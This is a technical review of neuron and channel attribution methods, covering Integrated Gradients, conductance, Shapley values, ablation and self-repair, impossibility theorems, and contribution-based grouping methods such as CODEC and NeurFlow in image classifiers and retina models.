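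In such games, only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms that closely resemble the ones above: completeness, symmetry, zero for a player who changes nothing, and additivity over games. Two different methods can both be unique because their uniqueness theorems concern different objects. A game with two players has only four values, one for each coalition, while a network also has an output for every intermediate activation. When those outputs are included, the Shapley value is just one of the path averages that the repaired theorem allows. With $n$ units, it averages over the $n!$ paths that switch the units one at a time.

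The two methods disagree when intermediate values matter. In the pipeline example, the smaller firm adds \$100 to the cost if it joins first and \$26.80 if it joins second, so its Shapley share is the average, \$63.40, instead of \$50. For $x_1^{100} x_2$, the Shapley value gives the two variables equal credit because both are needed to make the product nonzero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call this naive given the structure of the function, but equal credit would suit an analyst who only wants to know what happens when a unit is present or absent.

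The Shapley value also avoids some of the problems with gradients. It gives each unit 0.5 for $\max(h_1, h_2)$, where straight-line attributions do not exist. In the two-unit normalisation example from the previous section, the Shapley values are about 1.21 and −0.21, and the tiny constant in the divisor hardly affects them. They are also much closer to the effects of ablation than the straight-line hidden IG scores.

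The disadvantage is the amount of computation, since an exact calculation for 20 units needs the target for more than a million coalitions. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the method practical for an image classifier by sampling the orders in which units join and concentrating the samples on the filters most likely to rank near the top. They replaced the output of an absent filter with its mean, and used the network's performance over many images as the value of a coalition. Their game included filters from all layers at once, so the scores divide a single total across the whole network, while the conductances in each layer add up to the full total. The scores measure a filter's contribution to the network's overall performance, so they do not explain a single prediction.

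The theorem behind the Shapley value does not transfer easily to other settings either. Skibski notes in a doctoral thesis on coalitional games that the four axioms no longer give a unique answer when a coalition's value also depends on how the remaining players group themselves. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) question whether the axioms are relevant to feature attribution in *Beyond Shapley Values*.

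### Whether completeness is worth having

All these uniqueness arguments assume completeness or something that implies it. In the comments under Apollo Research's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt rejected completeness as a requirement, though he stressed that he was not very confident. He saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, and he thought no sensible method could satisfy completeness. He took the same view of attribution in general, including credit for decisions.

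Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the post, asked whether Greenblatt was also sceptical of Shapley values in ordinary coalition games. Bushnaq sees completeness as a way of normalising the scores, and he thinks scores with no bound of any kind are not really attributions. He was not certain either, and pointed out that the post's title calls Integrated Gradients only a "decent" method.

The product network supports Greenblatt. A score of 1 for each unit correctly describes the effect of removing it, but completeness forces at least one score below 1. Similarly, if a motion needs two votes to pass and gets exactly two, giving each voter half the credit hides the fact that losing either vote would have defeated it.

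Bushnaq's reply is persuasive when the question is how to divide a total, such as when an analyst says that a channel supplied a third of a logit. But completeness bounds the individual scores only when they are all known to have the same sign. In the normalisation example, the scores from straight-line hidden IG move apart without limit as the constant in the divisor shrinks, although their sum stays correct. Non-decreasing positivity guarantees that the scores share a sign for targets that never decrease between baseline and actual state, but few trained networks are likely to meet that condition.

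Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, take a position between the two. They argue that a correct overall total does not ensure a faithful explanation, so they also encourage attributions to add up within smaller regions, though only approximately. An exact version can be impossible when units interact. In the product network, if the scores in every group of units had to sum to the effect of removing that group, each unit would need a score of 1, but the two scores would also have to sum to 1.

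## Do contributions predict the effect of removing units?

Removing one unit and removing several units at once can have very different effects. Suppose that either of two units is enough to saturate the target:

$$y = \min(h_1 + h_2,\, 1), \qquad h_1 = h_2 = 1 .$$

Setting one unit to zero has no effect on the target, which stays at 1 because the other unit is sufficient. Setting both to zero lowers the target to 0, an effect of 1. By symmetry, each unit's fair share of that total is 0.5. An analyst might want to know any of these three values.

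ActGrad gives each unit 0, because the target is flat at the actual state. This matches the effect of removing either unit alone, but not the effect of removing both. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the target rises until both activations reach 0.5 and is flat after that, so straight-line hidden IG gives each unit 0.5. These scores sum to the effect of removing both units, but neither matches the effect of removing one, which is 0.

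A better formula for the scores would not help if the analyst predicts the effect of removing a set of units by adding their scores. Removing either unit alone has an effect of 0, so each score must be 0, but removing both has an effect of 1, so the scores must sum to 1.

The product network has the opposite pattern:

| | $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$ | $h_1 h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in $y$ after removing one unit | 0 | 1 |
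| Fall in $y$ after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| ActGrad for each unit | 0 | 1 |
| Straight-line hidden IG for each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Straight-line hidden IG gives the same scores in both networks, although removing one unit leaves the output unchanged in the first and reduces it to zero in the second. In the first network, conductance gives $h_1$ all the credit if $h_1$ reaches 1 before $h_2$ begins to rise.

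### Removing one unit

The experiment in which activation had a correlation of 0.07 with the effect of ablation also covered three gradient methods. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran a similar test on their review classifier, using 100 sentences. The correlations were:

| Score | Inception | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ActGrad | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
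| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

For Inception, each method's correlation seems to be calculated over the ten filters that method scored highest, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method could reach a correlation of 1 even if all its scores were twice as large as they should be.

Dhamdhere and colleagues discount ActGrad's lead because they argue that removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, which artificially favours ActGrad. The test does suit ActGrad, which estimates the effect of removing a filter and, like the ablation but unlike conductance, uses a baseline of zero.

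But ActGrad was the better method for predicting what happens when one filter is removed, so its advantage is artificial only if the analyst wants to know something else. The design also did not guarantee its success, since strong saturation or thresholds would have ruined its estimates. The correlation of 0.92 suggests that removing one filter from Inception is usually a small enough change for a linear approximation to work.

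The negative correlation for internal influence is a more serious failure. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the factors that internal influence leaves out. One of these factors, the word embedding, is mostly negative in this network.

A more recent test also favours the simple gradient. *FlyHack* (2026) used models of a fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. It replaced each of 604 connections in turn and recorded the effect, which gives an exact ranking to compare with the attributions. Testing ten models on two behaviours produced 20 rankings. Of the 400 connections that make up the top 20 in each ranking, Integrated Gradients left 127 out of its own top 40, while first-order attribution patching left out 72.

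These scores are for connections, not units, but the result fits the theory. *FlyHack* notes that its Integrated Gradients path differs from 604 separate paths that each change one connection. As with hidden units, only the separate paths would reproduce the effect of each replacement exactly.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution do not include conductance. Some instead multiply the averaged gradient by the total change in activation.

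### Removing several units

Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters from Inception in order of conductance until the predicted label changed. This took an average of 3.7 filters. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the label changed for only 5 images, so removing ten filters is not usually enough by itself to change the label.

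This is good evidence that the filters with high conductance matter, but it doesn't show that conductance finds them better than ActGrad does, because the experiment compared conductance only with internal influence. It also doesn't fully support the claim that 5 to 10 filters "account for" a classification. The experiment shows that removing these filters changes the network's label, but showing that they are sufficient would require keeping them and removing the others. The number of filters that must be removed to change the label also depends on how close the second-ranked label was to begin with.

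A separate experiment tested whether the scores find filters that are useful for recognising a whole class. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. They averaged each filter's scores over about 30 training images per label, selected the filters with the highest averages, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives its average accuracy in percent over the four sets, where guessing would give 20:

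| Method used to select filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| ActGrad | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance did best at every size, and its lead was largest with five filters. On the water vessels, internal influence beat it once, with 15 filters, but the percentages imply that the test set had 82 images and the two methods differed by one image.

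Conductance therefore has an advantage for finding filters that characterise a class. However, the experiment trained a new classifier on the filters rather than removing anything from the original network. The original network may use the information in these filters differently.

Shrikumar and colleagues came closer to testing what the sum of the contributions predicts. In their classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 10 percent of units in a layer whose activations were furthest from their values for a black image, and reset them all to those values. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' contributions. The output was the top logit minus the average logit, so that a unit which raised every logit equally would count for nothing. The average absolute errors were:

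| Method | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 |

Conductance predicted the effect of removing a tenth of the layer's units no better than a single gradient did. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same result in other networks, because of saturation. In this network, though, averaging gradients along the path did not fix the errors, whatever their cause.

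DeepLIFT with its default settings reduced the error by 8 percent in the first layer and 43 percent in the second. The defaults apply a rule called RevealCancel to the fully connected layers. It separates the positive and negative inputs of each later unit, and averages their effects over the two orders in which they could be added. A small example shows why this can help. Suppose that

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad h_1 = 4, \quad h_2 = 5,$$

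with a baseline of zero. The ReLU stays off along the straight line from the baseline, so both straight-line hidden IG and ActGrad give each unit 0. But removing $h_2$ raises the target from 0 to 4. RevealCancel gives $h_1$ a score of 2 and $h_2$ a score of −2. The score for $h_2$ is only half the true effect, but it does show that the unit was suppressing the output.

The effect of removing many units in order of their contributions also depends on the layer. Lundstrom and colleagues averaged the conductance of each unit in ResNet-152 over the training images, then set more and more units to zero. In an early convolutional layer, accuracy fell rapidly when they removed the units with the highest conductance first. When they removed those with the lowest conductance first, accuracy stayed higher than when they removed units at random. In the dense layer just before the output layer, the order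 made little difference.

They suggest that importance is spread evenly across the dense layer because the network has to distinguish 1,000 categories. A test with a single category supports this. When they averaged conductance over pictures of lemons only, removing the highest-scoring units from either layer quickly destroyed the network's ability to recognise lemons. An average over all categories can therefore hide units that are essential to one of them.

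When the lowest-scoring units in the convolutional layer were removed first, accuracy on lemons became very high, but the median category did worse than under random removal. The smaller network may have recognised lemons better, or it may have called more things lemons. Either would raise accuracy on pictures of lemons, so that measure can't distinguish between them.

### Silent units that become active

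Removing some units can also switch on others that were inactive. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues used this to criticise a common way of finding important units, which is to look for the smallest set that preserves the output when all the others are set to zero.

They wrote a deliberately perverse algorithm to pursue this goal. At each step, it removes the active unit with the smallest absolute ActGrad score. Each removal changes the inputs to later layers and can switch on units that were silent for the original image. When the algorithm had removed 90 percent of the units in VGG-16, about 69 percent of those remaining had originally been silent. These units could not have helped produce the original output, so preserving the output is weak evidence that a set of units produced it.

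A more realistic method, which learns a multiplier for each unit, also kept some of these units. The share was about 8 percent when the multipliers started at 1 and higher when they started at random values. Khakzar and colleagues recommend ActGrad and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline because both multiply by a unit's activation and so never select a silent unit. The two methods chose increasingly similar units towards the end of the network, so the choice between them mattered mostly in earlier layers.

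The same behaviour makes ablation an imperfect standard for judging contributions. Suppose that a signal $u = 1$ drives a unit $h_1 = u$, and that a later unit $h_2$ acts as a backup:

$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 2h_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

In the intact network, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and the target is 1. Setting $h_1$ to zero raises the backup, $h_2$, to 1, so the target doesn't change. The ablation effect is therefore 0, while ActGrad and conductance both give $h_1$ a contribution of 1. Both results are correct, but they describe different computations, since $h_1$ supplied the whole output in the intact network and $h_2$ supplied it after the ablation.

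In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared two measures of each layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely next token when everything else stays fixed. The ablation effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output for another prompt and recompute the later layers.

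For most layers and prompts, ablation had the smaller effect, although the researchers had expected it to have the larger one because it also disrupts later layers. After they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, caused self-repair, but this model was trained without it.

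*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that self-repair also occurs when a single attention head is removed, in several families of models. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

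Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from the final normalisation layer. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation divides everything else by a smaller number. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 20, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.4 - 0.51 = -0.11$. A divisor only 2 percent smaller has hidden almost four-fifths of the loss.

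The choice of replacement value also affects this kind of repair. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a small model, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The divisor shrank for about 91 percent of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output from another text, for 99 percent when it was replaced with the mean, and for all of them when it was replaced with zero.

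Gradients partly account for the normalisation, because the derivative includes the effect of a small change in the divisor. They do not reflect a backup that is switched off, because its slope is zero. A unit with a large contribution and a small ablation effect may therefore have a backup, or its contribution may be wrong. To find out which, the experimenter can check whether later units changed after the ablation, or also remove the suspected backup.

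McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If so, ablation underestimates the importance of the units an analyst most wants to find. But their evidence comes from whole layers of one language model, so filters in image classifiers may not have backups to the same extent. The correlation of 0.92 in Inception doesn't rule out backups, because it would be the same if the network compensated for the same fraction of every ablation's effect.

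### An impossibility theorem and its scope

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and satisfy a form of linearity. The limit holds even when the software computes the scores perfectly. The linearity condition requires that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own term. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP meet both conditions.

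Suppose an analyst knows the scores and wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds to one variable near its actual value. For example, a small increase might raise the output or lower it. Call one description the default and the other the alternative. Sensitivity is the probability of choosing the alternative when it is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the default when that is true. Both are for the least favourable model that fits the description. According to the theorem, every rule based on the scores satisfies

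$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin toss does equally well.

Two functions of one variable show why. Let $A(h) = h$, and let $B(h)$ equal $3h$ up to $h = 0.5$ and $2 - h$ after that. With a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, both functions rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in $h$ from its actual value raises $A$ and lowers $B$. In general, however a function behaves near the actual value, we can give it any score by changing the curve far from that value.

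The theorem applies to changes within some interval around the actual value, and it requires the baseline to give some values outside that interval, so contributions can still be useful for predicting ablation. Removing $h$ completely, by returning it to the single baseline of 0, lowers both $A$ and $B$ by 1, as the scores predict. The scores can mispredict the effect when the replacement value differs from the baseline. If the experimenter sets $h$ to a dataset mean of 0.8, $A$ falls by 0.2 and $B$ rises by 0.2, even though $h$ has the same score for both. When several units interact, even returning one of them to its baseline can have an effect that the scores do not predict, as in the two networks at the start of this section.

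Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for input features, but the argument also applies to a hidden layer if $G$, the part of the network after it, can represent enough different functions. With the layer's activations as the inputs of $G$, straight-line hidden IG is complete and linear in the sense the theorem requires. The example also works for conductance, because if the target depends on only one unit, that unit's conductance equals the total change in the target, whatever path the layer's activations follow.

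The argument fails at the last layer before a linear output because $G$ can only be linear there, so the contributions correctly predict the effect of any change to the layer. The theorem also requires the variable to be able to both increase and decrease, and a ReLU unit with an activation of zero cannot decrease.

The gradient works better for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a variable. In the example, the gradient is 1 for $A$ and −1 for $B$, so ActGrad has the correct sign for both. An analyst who plans to adjust a unit slightly rather than remove it has good reason to use the gradient.

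Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, because a theorem about the worst-case model might not apply to ordinary ones. For the curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that any complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time, given a suitable baseline.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and tested whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. Since these tests changed single pixels and table entries, they don't show how well contributions would predict the effect of small changes to a hidden unit.

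Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, under certain assumptions about how quickly the output can change.

Measuring the effect of removing one hidden unit takes one extra forward pass, so testing each of the review classifier's 256 filters takes 256 passes per sentence. Testing every pair takes 32,640 passes, and with larger groups there are soon too many to test them all. An analyst looking for units that matter together therefore still needs scores, or some other guide, to decide which groups to test.

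## Groups of units that act together: image classifiers and the retina

One way to choose groups of units to test is to look for channels that make large contributions on the same images. Researchers first looked for such groups in models of the retina with only eight channels per layer, and later automated the search in image classifiers.

### Cell types in a model retina

Tanaka and colleagues scored the first hidden layer of a network that predicts the firing of ganglion cells. The layer has eight channels, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions. The channels stand for types of interneuron, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. Although the network learned only from responses to natural scenes, it reproduces several effects that physiologists had found with artificial stimuli. Tanaka and colleagues wanted to know which channels produce each effect.

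A flash that fills the whole screen drives every unit in a channel equally, so the contributions were summed within each channel, giving eight numbers for each moment. For a moving bar, they were summed along only one dimension, giving 288 numbers. A smaller model was then built from the channels with the largest contributions.

One of the effects is the omitted stimulus response. If a series of regular flashes stops, a ganglion cell fires a large burst at about the time it would have responded to the next flash. At 6 to 12 flashes per second, the delay of the burst is proportional to the interval between flashes, so the retina must keep some trace of the rhythm. In one earlier theory, interneurons oscillated in time with the flashes, but later recordings did not show these oscillations. Another theory combined ON cells, which respond to brightening, with OFF cells, which respond to darkening,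 but it could account for the shift in the start of the burst and not the shift in its peak.

The contributions suggested a new explanation, in which one OFF channel produces most of the small responses to the flashes and two ON channels produce the burst. The first ON channel has a filter with an early peak and a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes. The second has a later peak and a short tail, so it responds only to the last flash. When the flashes slow down, the first ON channel contributes less and the burst peaks later.

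The retina's response to motion reversal shows why the analysis needs a weight that changes with the stimulus. When a moving bar suddenly reverses, ganglion cells near the turning point fire together. A fixed weighted sum of the hidden units can't explain this burst because the units' activations cancel. The average gradients along the input path change sign rapidly around the reversal, so the units' contributions add up to a burst.

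Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) applied the same method in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* but explained the omitted stimulus response differently. They attributed it to two OFF cell types and one ON type whose filter has both a positive and a negative phase. A reduced model with only these three pathways reproduced the response's main features. A network trained on random flicker had no such ON type and did not produce the burst.

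Their explanation of latency coding, in which stronger flashes cause earlier responses, also changed. Tanaka and colleagues had found that slower inhibition from an ON channel cut short fast excitation from an OFF channel. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found excitation and delayed inhibition in both the ON and OFF pathways. The later explanation better fits an older experiment, in which the OFF pathway still showed latency coding when drugs blocked the ON pathway.

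These revisions show the limits of the method. The contributions add up exactly to the model's response, but another model might produce the same response in a different way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore compared their hidden units with recordings they had not used for training, from 43 interneurons in other retinas. On average, a recorded cell's best match in the model was about as close as its best match among the other recorded cells.

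This is good evidence that the model's units respond to light as real interneurons do. But it covers only the receptive field, and a unit's contribution also depends on its projective field. To test the proposed circuits, experimenters would have to silence or stimulate the interneurons and record from the ganglion cells.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also looked for groups of channels by sorting the contributions at each moment into four clusters, each with its own combination of channels. Natural scenes produced a wider range of combinations than random flicker, which mostly produced one. Because this kind of clustering puts each moment in a single cluster, it can't represent two groups as active at once.

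### How CODEC finds groups

CODEC (short for contribution decomposition), which Melander and colleagues published in March 2026, allows several groups to be active together. For ResNet-50, the procedure is:

1. Choose a target, which is the top logit for each image.
2. Compute each hidden unit's contribution with ten-step Integrated Gradients along the input path, for all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set.
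3. Add up the contributions over the positions of each channel.
4. Set negative totals to zero, which leaves the channels that raise the target.
5. Train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting table, which has one row per image and one column per channel.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of patterns and rebuilds each row by adding up a few of them. Melander and colleagues call these patterns modes. If $c$ is the list of channel contributions for one image, then

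$$c \approx \sum_k z_k\, m_k ,$$

where $m_k$ is the list of channel weights in mode $k$, none of them negative, and $z_k$ is the mode's loading, or strength, on that image. The encoder squashes each loading into the range from 0 to 1 and replaces any value below 0.9 with zero, so a mode is either off or almost fully on. Each layer has three times as many modes as channels.

An invented example with three channels and two modes shows the idea. Mode A is $(4, 2, 0)$ and mode B is $(0, 2, 5)$:

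| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Active modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 4 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Second image | 0 | 2 | 5 | B |
| Third image | 4 | 4 | 5 | A and B |

Channel 2 belongs to both modes. The autoencoder handles the third image by combining these two modes, whereas ordinary clustering would need a third cluster. In ResNet-50, the modes accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the contributions, averaged over the layers. The results changed little with the random seed, but they got worse when the autoencoder had no more modes than the layer had channels.

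Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings with each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels to find out what the mode is for. They often counted a mode as related to a class if the correlation was above 0.2. This threshold is lenient: each class has 50 images in the set, so a mode that was fully on for all 50 panda images and about 1,150 other images would pass.

### From early to late layers

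Melander and colleagues measured how unevenly the channels in each layer share the work. For $n$ channels, their measure, the Hoyer index, is

$$\frac{\sqrt n - \sum_j |c_j| \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt n - 1},$$

which is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one is active. Contributions of $(3, 4, 0, 0)$, for example, score $(2 - 7/5)/(2 - 1) = 0.6$. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they studied, and became sparser with depth. Some of this difference is to be expected. A contribution combines a change in activation with a gradient, and is small if either is small.

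Melander and colleagues also added up the positive contributions and the negative contributions within each channel. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also had large negative ones. This correlation weakened with depth, so the contributions of later channels tended to be mostly positive or mostly negative. They suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are strongly correlated across an image, and that the opposing contributions remove some of this redundancy.

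The network's design may also explain part of the trend. At ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the gradient of a logit is the same at every position in a channel, so with a baseline of zero, all of a channel's contributions to that logit have the same sign. Early layers don't have this constraint, and their noisier gradients could give any highly active channel large positive and negative totals.

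Contribution modes tracked the ImageNet classes more closely than activation modes did, especially in intermediate layers, and more closely than the contributions of single channels. Melander and colleagues note that the autoencoder never saw the class labels, though contributions already carry information about the predicted class because they are computed for that class's logit. Suppose that a channel in the last convolutional layer is equally active for a panda and a violin, with a total effect of 6 on the panda logit and −2 on the violin logit. Its contribution distinguishes the two pictures even though its activation is the same for both.

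A mode that correlates with a class does not necessarily detect the whole object. Two modes in an intermediate layer correlated strongly with "violin". When Melander and colleagues mapped the pixels that affected the output through these modes, the maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes.

### Removing and keeping groups

Melander and colleagues also tested whether a mode's channels help the network recognise a class, since correlation alone does not prove this. They found the mode most correlated with the class, ranked the channels by their weights in it, and either removed the top channels or kept only those.

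For the class "black widow", a kind of spider, they used the two most correlated modes. Removing the top 2 percent of channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network still recognised black widows but failed on other classes.

When Melander and colleagues sampled other classes, contribution modes again identified the important channels more reliably than activation modes. With contribution modes, fewer channels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the target class. Removals became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. The researchers also applied the method to a broader category by combining all the modes that correlated with dogs. Removing the top channels of these modes from late layers left the network unable to classify dogs but had little effect on other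 images.

Removing the selected channels gives stronger evidence than keeping only those channels, because a network that labelled every picture "black widow" would also score perfectly on black widows and zero on everything else. Ruling this out requires a count of false positives, which Leino and colleagues did report in their similar experiment.

Neither test shows that the autoencoder is necessary. Dhamdhere and colleagues had used a much simpler method, ranking filters by their average conductance over a class. Melander and colleagues compared their best panda mode with the average contributions for pandas and found a correlation of 0.6, but they did not test whether the mode worked better than the average for choosing which channels to remove.

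### A vision transformer

In the ablation tests on ViT-B, a vision transformer, Melander and colleagues treated the image patches as positions and summed each unit's contributions over them. They did this for the residual stream, the MLP units and the attention units, although only the residual stream gives complete sums. Contributions were again sparser than activations, but unlike in ResNet-50, activation modes correlated better with the classes than contribution modes did.

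The contribution modes were nevertheless more useful for ablation. Melander and colleagues ran six trials per layer, each with ten random target classes and ten images per class. They removed between 1 and 99 percent of the units, in order of their weight in the chosen mode, and compared how much accuracy fell on the target class with how much it fell on another random class.

In the residual stream, removing units chosen from contribution modes hurt the target class more than the other class, and this difference mostly grew towards the last blocks. In the deeper half of the network, removing units chosen from activation modes hurt the other class more, so choosing units by their correlation with the class would have picked the wrong ones. Melander and colleagues suggest that some units are strongly active for a class but suppress it, as inhibitory neurons do.

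The autoencoder may have put activations at a disadvantage here. Its modes and loadings can't be negative, so it can't reconstruct negative activations, which are common in a residual stream. Melander and colleagues trained it on the positive contributions but on activations of both signs. They say they mostly kept the settings from ResNet-50. The comparison would have been fairer if they had also split the activations by sign.

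The effects were smaller for the MLP and attention units, because even removing all of either kind from one block has a limited effect. The effect of contribution modes came close to this limit for MLP units in the tenth block and reached about half of it for attention units in the last few blocks. The contributing attention units were spread across the heads almost as evenly as they would be by chance, which suggests that individual heads specialise very little.

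### Surprising responses in the retina

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to retina models that predict the responses of 4 to 17 ganglion cells at once. To get a single target, they used surprisal, which is higher for less probable responses:

$$I(r) = -\log_2 P(r) = a\,(r - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(r - \mu) + b .$$

Here $r$ is the list of firing rates, $\mu$ is their mean, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the cells vary together. Both $a$ and $b$ are constants.

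A hidden unit with a positive contribution to surprisal may be either increasing or reducing a cell's firing. Suppose a cell has a mean rate of 10 and a variance of 4. Rates of 14 and 6 are equally surprising, since both give $4^2/4 = 4$ before scaling. As with entropy, the contributions can also sum to a negative number. This happens if a blank screen silences the cell and the stimulus brings it to its mean rate, which is less surprising than silence.

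The modes were active at different times and drove different cells. Melander and colleagues grouped the ganglion cells by the modes that drove them and found the same three groups with modes from either the first or the second layer. They also looked at each cell's instantaneous receptive field, the gradient of its response with respect to the stimulus at a given moment. One mode acting alone could produce similar receptive fields in several cells, while combinations of modes produced a wider variety, from a centre with an opposing surround to oriented and textured patterns.

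This may explain how a cell's receptive field changes from moment to moment, although Melander and colleagues tested it only in models. They present the modes as hypotheses to test in experiments on real interneurons.

### How causal is a contribution?

Melander and colleagues describe a contribution as "a direct causal measure" and say that activation methods need ablations to demonstrate an effect. The description is partly right, because gradients are computed through the operations that produce the network's output, while a correlation between an activation and a label is not.

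A contribution can still differ from the effect of a particular intervention, as the product network and the unit with a backup showed. Contributions therefore need ablations to confirm them too, and Melander and colleagues' best causal evidence comes from their ablations.

Units in the same mode contribute on the same images, but showing that they interact requires a separate test. For example, suppose one network's target is $h_1 + h_2$ and another's is $h_1 h_2$, and that the two activations are always equal and vary from image to image. The contributions rise and fall together in both networks, so an autoencoder could put both units in one mode. But in the first network each unit has the same effect whether or not the other is active, while in the second neither has any effect alone.

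An experimenter can check whether units interact by comparing the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. When both activations are 1, removing either unit alone lowers the target by 1 in both networks. Removing both units lowers it by 2 in the first network, which equals the sum, but by only 1 in the second.

### Links between groups

CODEC links each group to the output but not to groups in other layers. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, used Integrated Gradients to measure how one layer's channels affect the next. They start with a channel in the higher layer and find the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then look for a few channels in the layer below whose removal would change this list the most. Testing every combination would take too long, so they rank the lower channels with

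$$T_i = \sum_{v} h_i(v)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial u}{\partial h_i}\right|_{\frac{n}{N} h(v)} ,$$

where $u$ is the higher channel's activation, $v$ runs over the 50 patches and $N$ is 50 steps. The formula also sums over the positions in each channel, which the notation here omits. It is straight-line hidden IG with a baseline of zero, but the target is another hidden activation instead of the network's output.

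Cao and colleagues keep the channels with the largest absolute scores, usually 16, and repeat the process one layer down. They put two channels in the same group if some of the patches that activate them produce similar patterns in the network. The strength of the link between two groups is the sum of the rescaled scores between their channels. NeurFlow groups channels by what activates them and uses Integrated Gradients to select the channels and link the groups, whereas CODEC forms its groups from the contributions themselves.

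Cao and colleagues tested the scores on ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, an early version of Inception. They removed random sets of lower channels and counted how many of the original 50 patches stayed on the higher channel's list. For single channels, the correlation between the absolute score and the effect of removal was above 0.6 in every layer tested, and nearly perfect in some. The correlation declined as the sets grew to 50 channels, as one would expect if channels interact but their scores are simply added up.

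The selected channels also mattered to the final prediction. Removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of random channels, though random channels are a weak baseline. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the selected channels reduced accuracy almost to zero.

In a more practical test, Cao and colleagues examined pictures that ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "bee". They found one group of channels that responded to pink petals and another that responded to green backgrounds. Removing these groups changed the prediction from "bee" to something else, while removing random channels had a negligible effect. This suggests that the network relied partly on the flowers and leaves around bees.

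### Whether the longer calculation is needed

None of these experiments shows that Integrated Gradients finds better groups than ActGrad. Melander and colleagues compared the two methods only on running time and on maps of contributions, which looked similarly sparse. In their ablation tests, they compared contributions with activations. ActGrad also uses the gradient of the target, so it might provide most of the same advantage over activations. Running CODEC on ResNet-50 with ActGrad scores and repeating the ablations would show which method finds better groups in that network. Computing the scores would take about a third of the time that Integrated Gradients takes.

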